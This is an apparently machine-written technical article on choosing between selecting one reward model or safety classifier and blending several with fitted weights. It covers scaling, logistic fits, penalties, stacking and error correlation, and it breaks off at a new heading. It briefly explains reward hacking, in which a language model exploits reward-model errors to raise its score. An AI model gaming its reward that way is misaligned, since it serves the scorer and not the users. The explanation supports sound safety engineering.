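# Combining reward models or safety classifiers: fitted weights or one selected model

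## Reward models, safety classifiers and the choice between selecting and blending

Developers use other models to score what a large language model writes. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. A *safety classifier* reads a prompt, a response or both and estimates whether the text breaks a safety policy. Developers usually have more than one of each, because training produces several versions, other organisations publish their own, and a general-purpose language model can act as a *judge* when prompted to grade answers. The scores often disagree, but the developer needs a single score for each output. The developer can either select the best scorer and drop the rest, or add the scores together with a weight on each.

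### Reward models

Reward models learn from *preference data*, which consists of prompts, each with two candidate responses and a label showing which is preferred (*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, 2026). The labels come from human annotators or, often, from other language models. Developers usually build a reward model by adding a new output layer to a trained language model, so that it produces a single number as its score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, does this with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters.

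Training ties the scores to the labels through a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $s(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The *score difference* is $d = s(x, y^+) - s(x, y^-)$, and the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

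Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model until the average *log loss*, $-\log \sigma(d)$, over the pairs is small. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the model gets right by 2 and 2.13 for a pair that it gets wrong by 2.

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Two reward models can score the same response 3 and −40 and still agree on every comparison.

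A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of new pairs on which $d$ is positive, and it is well short of perfect. The small reward models trained in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reached 60 to 75% on validation pairs. Human annotators disagree on about a quarter of pairs or more, so some of the shortfall comes from the labels. None of the individual models in the ensemble experiments of *BaseReward* (2025) averaged above 81.0 on three benchmarks that combine images and text. A second model might catch some of the first one's errors.

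### Safety classifiers

The outputs of safety classifiers are more varied. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) is a language model that answers Yes or No to the question of whether a text violates a stated policy, and it turns the relative likelihood of the two tokens into a probability. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, do the same with the tokens "safe" and "unsafe":

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})$$

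where each $z$ is a *logit*, the network's raw value for a token before normalisation. This is the logistic function again, applied now to a difference between two tokens.

A weighted sum needs numbers, and not every safety classifier returns them. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns a probability and a yes-or-no label for each of eleven harm categories, plus an overall label. *FlexGuard* (2026) assigns a numeric risk score, with 81 to 100 reserved for extreme risk. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Qwen3Guard's generative version instead gives a label of safe, unsafe or controversial, a harm category and, for responses, a note of whether the model refused. Users choose between a strict mode that counts controversial cases as unsafe and a loose mode that counts them as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). To blend a classifier of this kind, the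 developer has to recode its labels as numbers, such as 0, ½ and 1, but these numbers still lack the finer differences in confidence that a probability can show.

A threshold turns a score into an action. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for Bengali, refuses a prompt when its unsafe probability reaches 0.43, sends it to review when the classifier is too uncertain, and otherwise lets it through. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also raises the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.

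### Where the scores go

The simplest way to use a reward model's scores is to rank responses. In *best-of-K* sampling, a developer draws K responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also train on the scores, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm to shift the language model toward responses that score higher. This training risks *reward hacking*, in which the language model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving its responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a production chat system, guides training with a reward model that scores each response on its own. To evaluate the result, it adds a second model that compares two responses side by side, partly to limit reward hacking.

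The third use is blocking, which safety classifiers mostly handle. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers monitor an exchange as the model writes and can stop the response partway.

The measure used to pick the best option on validation data should fit how the score will be used. Ranking needs only the right order among responses to the same prompt. Blocking needs one threshold that works across all prompts, so the level of the score matters too. Training needs a score that stays accurate on outputs the language model did not produce before training began. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, found that its results were a good guide to best-of-K performance but were not sufficient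 to predict success in reinforcement learning, which also depends on the details of the training setup.

### Three choices of weights

Suppose the *pool* holds $M$ components, where a *component* is any one reward model, judge or safety classifier. Component $j$ gives an output the score $s_j(x, y)$, and the combined score is

$$S(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j \, s_j(x, y)$$

*Selection* gives a weight of 1 to the component that scores best on *validation data* ($n$ labelled examples kept out of training) and 0 to the others. *Blending* fits the weights to the same validation data and allows them any values. *Equal weights* sets every $w_j$ to $1/M$ and needs no validation labels. Coste and colleagues averaged five reward models this way, all trained on the same data and differing only in random seed.

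With three components, and weights that are not negative and sum to 1, every choice is a point on a triangle:

```
              (1, 0, 0)  component 1 only
                  /\
                 /  \
                / B  \        B = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), one possible blend
               /      \
              /   E    \      E = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), equal weights
             /          \
            /____________\
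    (0, 1, 0)            (0, 0, 1)
 component 2 only     component 3 only
```

Blending can divide the weight among the components in any proportion, including giving it all to one component, which is the only option under selection. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 doesn't affect ranking, since doubling every weight doubles every score difference and leaves the order unchanged. It does matter if the developer wants to read the result as a probability, because the size of the weights then determines how confident the combined score is. A fit can also give a component a negative weight, which an ordinary weighted average doesn't allow. Sometimes there is a good reason for this, such as when one component mostly tracks length and subtracting it corrects another that overrates long answers. Sometimes the fit has only followed noise.

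The scores also need comparable scales. If one component scores outputs from 0 to 100 and another usually scores them from −5 to 5, a plain average ranks outputs nearly the same way as the first component alone. Dividing each component's scores by their standard deviation fixes this and requires a sample of outputs but no labels.

### Why the best blend cannot lose on the validation data

Selection is blending with all weights but one forced to zero. Let $L(w)$ be the loss of the combined score on the validation data, and let $e_j$ be the corner where component $j$ has all the weight. Then

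$$\min_{w} L(w) \;\le\; \min_{j} L(e_j)$$

because the search on the left covers every corner and much else. It covers the centre as well, so the best blend also does at least as well as equal weights. None of this depends on the quality of the components: a pool of random number generators obeys the same inequality. For just that reason it carries no information about new data. A blend that leads the best component by two points on validation data may have found something real, or it may have bent $M$ weights around the accidents of $n$ examples. What matters is performance on outputs that had no part in the fitting.

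Even on the validation data, the guarantee holds only if fitting and evaluation use the same loss, which they often do not. Accuracy changes in jumps and gives a fitting algorithm no slope to follow, so developers tend to fit weights to log loss and then report accuracy. An invented example with two components and ten validation pairs illustrates the problem. The first three rows give score differences, so a positive number means a correct ranking.

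| | Component A | Component B | Blend fitted to log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 pairs | +0.5 | +1 | +1.43 |
| 2 pairs | +0.5 | −1 | −1.38 |
| 1 pair | −6 | +1 | +1.12 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean log loss | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Component A ranks more pairs correctly than B, but its one mistake is very large. Log loss penalizes that mistake so heavily that the fit gives A almost no weight (about 0.05, compared with about 1.4 for B). The blend has a lower log loss than either component but ranks fewer pairs correctly than A alone, so a developer selecting by accuracy would have kept A.

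### Training, validation and test data

To learn how a choice performs on new outputs, developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They train the components on *training data*, select a component or fit weights on *validation data*, and measure the outcome on *test data*, which they did not use in either step. *ShieldGemma* used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing, and selected the best saved versions of each model on validation data. *BanglaVeilGuard* has 1,664 training examples and only 348 for calibrating the classifier and setting its thresholds.

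Training data are a poor choice for fitting weights, because a component that has memorised its training pairs scores almost perfectly on them and gets too much weight. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does fit weights on training data, but as part of building one composite model. Its method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones, and refits all the weights to the training error after every addition. The composite still needs to be evaluated on fresh data.

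Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers and chose the weight within each pair that minimised the share of successful attacks on the test set. Tuning on the test data inflates the advantage they report for the blends, but probably only slightly, because each pair had one weight to tune, the data held about 7,000 exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. With twenty weights and a few hundred examples, the same procedure could show a gain where none exists.

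### Averaging parameters and routing

Parameter averaging and routing are easy to confuse with blending. Blending runs every component that has a non-zero weight and adds up the scores. Parameter averaging merges several networks into one, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. *Routing* chooses which component to use for each input, which makes sense when components have clear specialities. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives an example from translation. A 2022 metric with 550 million parameters picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, against 80% for the far larger GPT-4o, but from Chinese to English its accuracy was 59% against GPT-4o's 77%. Selecting either one for both directions would mean accepting lower accuracy in one of them.

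Some systems both select and blend. In Anthropic's production system, a *linear probe* scores all traffic. This classifier reads the guarded model's internal activations and needs very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the larger classifier's. So the weights are (1, 0) for most inputs and (0.55, 0.45) for the rest. Taking the lowest score in the pool is also a kind of routing, since a different component can supply that score for each input. Coste and colleagues tested this cautious rule against the plain average.

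### What decides between selecting and blending

A blend improves on its best component only where that component is wrong and another is right. The relevant measure is the *error correlation*, $\rho$, which is how far two components err in the same direction on the same outputs. Cunningham and colleagues gained more from pairing the probe with a fine-tuned classifier than from pairing two fine-tuned classifiers, and the probe's predictions were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' were with each other. Similarly, in *BaseReward*, adding a reward model trained only on text to an ensemble of image-and-text models raised the average on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7.

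The amount of validation data limits how much of such a gain a developer can capture, because every additional weight must be estimated from the same $n$ examples. Blending also takes more compute at run time, since ten components require ten evaluations of each output. The extra compute is smaller if some components are lightweight, such as probes, which reuse activations that the guarded model has already computed.

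A reward model or blend that does well in validation can still fail once a language model is trained against it. Coste and colleagues note that if one component overrates some kind of response, averaging does not stop the language model from learning to exploit the error. Selecting a single component does not prevent this either, because that component's errors then enter the score undiluted. Both selection and blending also depend on sound validation data. If a component was trained on the validation examples, or someone has tampered with the labels, that will affect which component is chosen or how the weights are fitted. Equal weights avoid this problem because they use no validation labels, but they give a bad component as much weight as the others.

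## How one component is selected and how weights are fitted

Selection and blending start from the same table, which has a row for each of the $n$ validation examples and a column for each of the $M$ components. For preference pairs, the entry $d_{ij}$ is component $j$'s score for the preferred response in pair $i$ minus its score for the rejected one, so a positive entry means the component ranked the pair correctly. For safety classifiers, each row holds the components' scores for one item and its label, harmful or harmless. Both procedures use only these stored values, so neither needs to run the components again.

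Six invented pairs and two components are enough to show most of what can happen:

| Pair | Component A | Component B | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Ranked correctly | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mean log loss | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

A gets pairs 3 and 5 wrong, and B gets pairs 1 and 4 wrong. On each of those pairs the other component is right by a wider margin, so the plain average ranks all six correctly. With weight $w$ on A and $1-w$ on B, the blend ranks pairs 1 and 4 correctly when $2w - (1-w) > 0$, which means $w > 1/3$. It ranks pair 3 correctly when $-w + 2(1-w) > 0$, which means $w < 2/3$. It ranks pair 5 correctly when $w < 3/4$, and pairs 2 and 6 correctly at any weight. Every $w$ between 1/3 and 2/3 therefore ranks all six pairs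 correctly.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Multiplying all of B's scores by 10 would not change its rankings, but the plain average would become −4, 5.5, 9.5, −4, 7.25 and 3. A's scores would have almost no effect on that average, which ranks four pairs correctly, the same four as B alone.

Let $\tau_j$ be the typical size of component $j$'s score differences (their root mean square), and let $z_{ij} = d_{ij}/\tau_j$ be the rescaled difference. Then

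$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} d_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \tau_j \, z_{ij}$$

so an unscaled average is really a weighted one, with weights proportional to each component's spread. Spread depends on how someone trained the component and need not have anything to do with its accuracy. Selection by accuracy is immune to this, and so is a logistic fit without constraints, because multiplying a column by 10 simply divides its fitted weight by 10. Equal weights, weights that must sum to one, and penalties on the size of the weights all depend on the scale.

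The usual remedy is to convert each component's scores to *z-scores* by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, and *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that it can differ from one prompt to the next. A standard deviation taken across many prompts partly measures those meaningless shifts. It is safer to divide by $\tau_j$, which compares only responses to the same prompt and needs no labels, since squaring removes the sign. In the six-pair table, $\tau$ is 1.37 for A and 1.26 for B, so those two hardly need rescaling.

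*Min-max scaling* maps each score to the range from 0 to 1. The developer clips the score $s$ to between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$, then computes $(s-l)/(u-l)$. *METAMETRICS-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) does this for a blend of translation metrics. It clips MetricX-23 to between 0 and 25 and then inverts it, so that 1 always means a perfect translation. Published limits like these are fairly safe, but limits taken from the data are risky because one extreme score can squeeze all the others into a narrow band. Clipping prevents this but gives all scores beyond a limit the same value.

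A developer with spare labels can instead calibrate each component to them. For a reward model, the developer fits one number $\beta_j$ so that $\sigma(\beta_j d_{ij})$ matches the labels as well as possible. For the six pairs, $\beta$ is 0.98 for A and 0.69 for B, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73% for A and 67% for B. A safety classifier also needs an intercept, because its scores can all be too high or all be too low.

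In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use "calibration" in another sense, to mean removing a reward model's preference for long answers. They estimate the average reward at each response length with a local regression and subtract it, which requires scored outputs but no human labels. This raised scores on the benchmark RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. It makes sense to do this before fitting weights, because otherwise the length preferences of several components can add up in the weighted sum.

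Rescaling doesn't change the fact that, in a sum, a high score can make up for a low one. That is fine when all the components are noisy estimates of the same quality. It is less welcome when one measures helpfulness and another harmlessness. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give the example of a response with a 90% chance of beating a reference response on each of two properties, and another with chances of 45% and 99%. In log-odds the first scores 2.20 + 2.20 and the second −0.20 + 4.60, so the raw sums are equal. Their remedy replaces each score with

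$$u_j(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(s_j(x,y) - s_j^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

where $s_j^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a response that counts as good enough. For harmlessness they use a stock refusal, and for helpfulness the 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled responses. If the judgements on the two properties are independent, the sum of the transformed scores is the log of the probability that the response is good on both. That probability is 81% for the balanced response and 45% for the lopsided one. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with a curve based on economists' models of utility, which gives more credit for improving a low score than for improving one that is already satisfactory. A weighted sum of transformed scores is still linear in the weights, so the fitting methods below work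 on it too.

### Selecting one component

Selecting one component means computing the chosen measure for each and keeping the one with the best value. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) do this within each training run. They save a reward model every 20 steps and keep the saved version with the highest validation accuracy. The selected model's score will tend to overstate its accuracy on new data, because the score is partly due to luck.

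Ties are common with small validation sets. On 200 pairs, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, so two components in a pool of twenty similar ones can easily tie for first. In the six-pair table, A and B tie at four correct. Log loss breaks the tie in favor of A, at 0.53 against 0.61 for B. These figures use calibrated scores, as the comparison should, because log loss depends on scale. A developer could just as reasonably keep whichever component costs less to run. Either rule is fine if the developer chooses it before seeing the results.

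Statisticians use a *discrete super learner* to select one component when the components must be trained on the same labelled data that is used to judge them. Phillips, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Practical considerations for specifying a super learner*. The developer splits the data into $V$ parts, or *folds*. For each fold, the developer trains every candidate on the other folds and measures its loss on the one left out. The developer then selects the candidate with the lowest average loss.

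Cross-validation doesn't change which component is selected from a pool of finished reward models. No training takes place, so each model's average accuracy over $V$ equal folds is the same as its accuracy on the whole table. Cross-validation becomes useful when the comparison includes a blend, because the blend's weights depend on the data.

### Fitting weights by logistic regression

The standard way to blend is to put the combined score into the Bradley-Terry model and minimise the log loss over all $n$ pairs:

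$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot d_i}\right), \qquad w \cdot d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j d_{ij}$$

For reward models, the developer fits the weights by logistic regression on the differences between two responses' scores. The regression has no intercept, because swapping the responses must change the predicted probability from $p$ to $1-p$. For safety classifiers, the developer fits $\sigma(b + \sum_j w_j s_j)$ to the labels of single items, and the intercept $b$ sets the overall level of the predicted probabilities.

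The slope of the loss shows which pairs matter:

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(-w \cdot d_i)\, d_i$$

The factor $\sigma(-w \cdot d_i)$ is the probability that the current blend gives to the wrong response. It is near 1 for pairs that the blend gets badly wrong, which move the weights a lot, and near 0 for pairs that it gets right by a wide margin, which hardly move them.

The loss is also *convex*, because its matrix of second derivatives is $\sum_i \sigma(w \cdot d_i)\,\sigma(-w \cdot d_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$, a sum of terms none of which adds downward curvature. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, and any sensible descent method ends up at the same loss from any starting point.

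But convexity does not guarantee that there is a minimum to reach, and in the six-pair example there isn't one. Equal weights already rank every pair correctly. Making both weights larger keeps the ranking and lowers the loss:

| Weights on A and B | Pairs ranked correctly | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 6 of 6 | 0.433 |
| (1, 1) | 6 of 6 | 0.264 |
| (2, 2) | 6 of 6 | 0.096 |
| (5, 5) | 6 of 6 | 0.0046 |
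| (10, 10) | 6 of 6 | 0.00003 |

If some weights $w$ give $w \cdot d_i > 0$ for every pair, then multiplying them by a constant $c$ changes each term of the loss to $\log(1 + e^{-c\, w \cdot d_i})$, which shrinks toward zero as $c$ grows. The loss never reaches zero, so no finite weights minimize it. Statisticians call such data *separable*. Fitting software will usually run until it hits its step limit and return its current weights.

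This does not make the rankings worse, but it makes the blend far too confident. With weights (10, 10), the blend gives every correct ranking a probability of at least 99.995%, based on only six pairs. Data can also be separable when the components are poor, because when $M$ is at least as large as $n$, some set of weights nearly always gives $w \cdot d_i = 1$ for every pair.

### Constraints and penalties

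Requiring the weights to be non-negative does not stop the growth, since (10, 10) satisfies that rule as well as (1, 1) does. It does prevent large weights of opposite sign on components that are near-copies of each other. For such a pair, the loss depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights, so the data barely determine how to divide it, and an unconstrained fit may return 5 and −4 where 0.5 and 0.5 would do about as well. The large opposite weights then magnify slight disagreements between the two components on new outputs. The rule also excludes the occasional useful negative weight, such as one that corrects for length.

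Weights that must be non-negative and sum to one have a best value because they cannot grow without limit. For the six pairs, the best weights are 0.57 on A and 0.43 on B, with a mean log loss of 0.43. However, the constraint prevents the blend from adjusting its confidence. It ranks pair 3 correctly with a probability of only 57%, and this would not change even with much more evidence for a higher probability. A developer can restore the confidence by multiplying the blend by a fitted scale $\beta$, but on separable data $\beta$ grows without limit, just as the unconstrained weights did.

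A penalty avoids this trade-off. *Ridge* regression adds a charge for large weights, and the developer minimises

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j^2$$

For any $\lambda$ above zero, the penalty eventually outweighs the gain from larger weights, so the best weights are finite, and there is exactly one set of them. In the six-pair example they are (0.19, 0.14) for $\lambda = 10$, (0.93, 0.84) for $\lambda = 1$ and (2.29, 2.21) for $\lambda = 0.1$. All three sets rank every pair correctly. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, known as the *lasso*, also keeps them finite. It tends to set some weights to exactly zero, so the developer can stop running those components.

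Both penalties pull the weights toward zero, where every output gets the same combined score. With little data, pulling them toward equal weights is more natural. The penalty becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j (w_j - c/M)^2$, where $c$ sets the size of the average. A very large $\lambda$ gives equal weights, a small one gives nearly the unpenalised fit, and values in between mix the two. Penalising only the differences among the weights, and not their overall size, would fail in the six-pair example, because the plain average separates the data and nothing stops the weights from growing. The developer therefore has to choose $c$ in advance or penalise it as well.

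### Stacking and out-of-fold scores

Fitting a second model to the outputs of several others is much older than reward models. Phillips and colleagues trace the idea of combining algorithms to the statistician George Barnard in the early 1960s. David Wolpert proposed a general method in 1992 and named it *stacking*. In 1996 Leo Breiman fitted the weights by least squares with a non-negativity constraint. His components were regression trees of different sizes and linear regressions with different numbers of variables. Ting and Witten (1999) say the constraint was crucial for beating the single best component. This is perhaps unsurprising, since trees that differ only in size are very similar, and unconstrained weights do the most harm when components are similar.

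Stacking is designed for components that have to learn from the same labelled examples as the weights. To keep memorised examples from inflating a component's weight, it uses *out-of-fold scores*, each of which comes from a version of the component that never saw the example:

1. Divide the labelled examples into $V$ folds, and keep pairs that share a prompt together.
2. For each fold, train every component on the other folds and score the examples in the fold left out.
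3. Join the scores from all the folds into one table with $n$ rows and $M$ columns.
4. Fit the weights to this table.
5. Train each component once more on all the examples, and apply the weights to these final versions.

In *Super learning in the SAS system* (2018), the joined column for each component has one entry for every label. Every label therefore helps both to train the components and to fit the weights. This requires $V + 1$ training runs per component. Phillips and colleagues put the usual number of folds between 2 and 20 and recommend more folds for smaller samples. With 20 folds, each fold's training run uses 95% of the data.

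van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, took stacking from a practical technique to one with a theoretical guarantee. Earlier theory had justified using cross-validation to select one learner from many, and they extended it to weighted combinations. With enough data, the result does about as well as the best combination available from the given components. The guarantee is about large samples and says nothing definite about 300 preference pairs. In the working-paper version, van der Laan and colleagues also suggest cross-validating the combination step itself, to keep it from over-fitting.

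Developers who combine published reward models can skip to step 4 if none of the models trained on the validation data, because the original table already holds out-of-sample scores. They still need folds for some decisions, such as how strong to make the penalty. They can choose its strength by fitting the weights on $V - 1$ folds at several values of $\lambda$ and comparing the losses on the fold left out.

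The other decision is whether to blend at all. Phillips and colleagues recommend including the blend as a candidate in the discrete super learner, alongside the individual components. The best blend cannot do worse than a single component on the data used to fit its weights, but it can on held-out folds. If it does, the procedure selects a single component.

The six pairs can serve as six folds. With $\lambda = 1$, fitting the weights on five pairs and testing on the sixth ranks the held-out pair correctly all six times, while A or B alone ranks four of the six correctly. But leaving out pair 3 raises A's share of the total weight from 0.53 to 0.65, just under the 2/3 at which the blend would start to misrank that pair.

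### Measures without a gradient

The developer may care more about accuracy, or about how well the ranking of outputs agrees with human scores, than about log loss. Both measures stay constant and then jump as the weights change, so neither has a useful gradient. In the six-pair example, as the weight on A rises from 0 to 1, the number of correctly ranked pairs is 4 below 1/3, 6 between 1/3 and 2/3, 5 between 2/3 and 3/4, and 4 above 3/4.

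With a few components, the developer can try every combination of weights on a grid. Ahrabian and colleagues did this for reward models that rate several attributes of a response, such as coherence and verbosity. They searched weights in steps of 0.05, with negative values for some attributes, and kept the combination that ranked the most validation pairs correctly. A grid with 21 values per weight has 441 combinations for two components, about 4 million for five, and more than 16 trillion for ten.

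*Bayesian optimisation* searches larger spaces with far fewer trials. The developer evaluates a handful of weight vectors and fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the measure at untried weights and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The developer then tries weights where the prediction or the uncertainty is high, and repeats the cycle. Anugraha and colleagues started from 5 points and ran 100 steps, keeping every weight between 0 and 1. They maximised Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Only three of the nine metrics in their main pool ended with a weight above zero. Their approach comes from the more general *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024), which also tried weighting products of metrics and found that a plain weighted sum did better.

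Bayesian optimisation is most useful when each trial takes a lot of compute. Here the scores are already in the table, so testing new weights usually takes only one multiplication and a count, and a developer could run thousands of random trials with the same effort. Optimising the final measure directly also may not give the best result on that measure. Phillips and colleagues note that in some classification problems, methods that minimise log loss reach a higher AUC (the chance of scoring a random positive item above a random negative one) than methods that maximise AUC directly. A reasonable approach is to fit one blend to log loss and another to the final measure, then compare them on folds that neither has used.

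### Greedy ensemble selection

*Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2004) describes a method halfway between selection and blending, developed for libraries of thousands of models. The developer starts with the best single component, then repeatedly adds whichever component most improves the average of those chosen so far. Each step only requires computing the performance measure, so the method works as easily for accuracy as for log loss. Caruana and colleagues tested it on seven problems and ten measures.

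If the developer allows the same component to enter more than once, the average becomes weighted. After $T$ steps, each weight is a multiple of $1/T$. One step is ordinary selection, and many steps can approximate any non-negative weights that sum to one. On the six pairs, the first step selects A on the log-loss tie-break. Adding A again leaves the count at four, while adding B raises it to six. A third step would change A's weight to 1/3 or 2/3, and either weight would produce at least one tied pair, so the procedure stops at equal weights.

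Stopping a greedy search early works much like a penalty, because a blend of two or three components can fit only a little of the noise in the data. However, the search never tests a pair of components that would do well together unless one of them improves the blend enough by itself to be selected. It also cannot assign negative weights.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

All the weights so far are the same for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid: a safety score should count heavily on a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and very little on a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, computes 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a *gate* reads the prompt and returns 19 weights, which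 are non-negative and sum to one. The combined score is

$$S(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{19} g_j(x)\, s'_j(x,y)$$

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so both responses in a pair get the same weights. The difference between their combined scores is therefore still a weighted sum of the differences in their component scores.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues first fit the 19 scores to human and machine ratings. Most of these scores rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot subtract this effect. So they replace each score with $s'_j = s_j - \lambda_j s_{\text{verbosity}}$, choosing $\lambda_j$ to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They then freeze the part that produces the scores and train only the gate, on preference pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss and a fitted scale $\beta$ that controls how confident the blend's predictions are.

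ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. That is a large gain for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the gate. The comparison does not include the same 19 scores combined with fixed weights, so the additional ratings data may account for much of the difference.

A gate also needs far more data than fixed weights do. ArmoRM's gate has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or roughly six million parameters instead of 19 fixed weights, and its training used ten preference datasets. A gate is also harder to inspect, because no single set of weights describes the model on every prompt. For this reason *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing how reward models work internally, approximates ArmoRM with the plain mean of its 19 scoring directions. ArmoRM's components are 19 outputs of one network,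 which produces them in a single pass along with the prompt features that the gate takes as input. A gate over separate reward models would have to take its features from one of them or from another model.

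## How correlated errors limit what blending can gain

The plain average ranked all six invented pairs correctly because A and B misranked different pairs. If B had also misranked pairs 3 and 5, no non-negative weights could have corrected them, because such weights can only cancel errors that the components do not share. For two components, a short calculation shows how much blending can still gain.

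### Two components

Suppose a developer has rescaled both components so that each one's score difference equals the true difference in quality plus an error. The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ average zero over many pairs. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, with component 1 the better of the two ($\sigma_1 < \sigma_2$), and their correlation is $\rho$. With weight $w$ on component 1 and $1-w$ on component 2, the blend's error is $w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$, and its variance is

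$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the best weight and the variance that goes with it:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad V(w^*) = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Weighting forecasts by their past errors goes back to Bates and Granger in 1969, according to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026). Physicists use the same formula to combine measurements of one quantity, as Lista explains in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016).

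If component 1 starts with all the weight, moving a small weight $\varepsilon$ to component 2 changes the variance by about $-2\varepsilon(\sigma_1^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2)$, which is a reduction only if $\rho < \sigma_1/\sigma_2$. The best weight on component 1, $w$, is exactly 1 when $\rho = \sigma_1/\sigma_2$ and above 1 when $\rho$ is higher. Because the variance is a single bowl-shaped curve in $w$, if the weights cannot be negative, the lowest variance in either case is at $w = 1$, which is the same as selecting component 1 alone.

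With $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 1.2$, the threshold is 0.83:

| Error correlation ρ | Best weight on component 1 | Error variance at that weight | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.997 | 1.09 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

Component 1 alone has an error variance of 1 in every row. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it ranks a pair with a true difference of 1 correctly 84% of the time. The best blend does so 90% of the time at $\rho = 0$ but only 86% at $\rho = 0.5$. At $\rho = 0.8$, the blend reduces error variance by only 0.3%, which is too little to justify running a second model.

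In this example, equal weights beat component 1 only when $\rho$ is below 0.65. Between 0.65 and 0.83, where fitting matters most, a blend beats component 1 only if its weights are roughly right, and it reduces variance by at most 5.5%.

The threshold depends on the relative size of the components' errors. If component 2's errors are twice as large as component 1's, component 2 stops helping once the correlation reaches $\rho = 0.5$. If their errors are equally large, the best weight is one half at any correlation below 1, and component 2 helps at least a little.

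### Can a negative weight be trusted?

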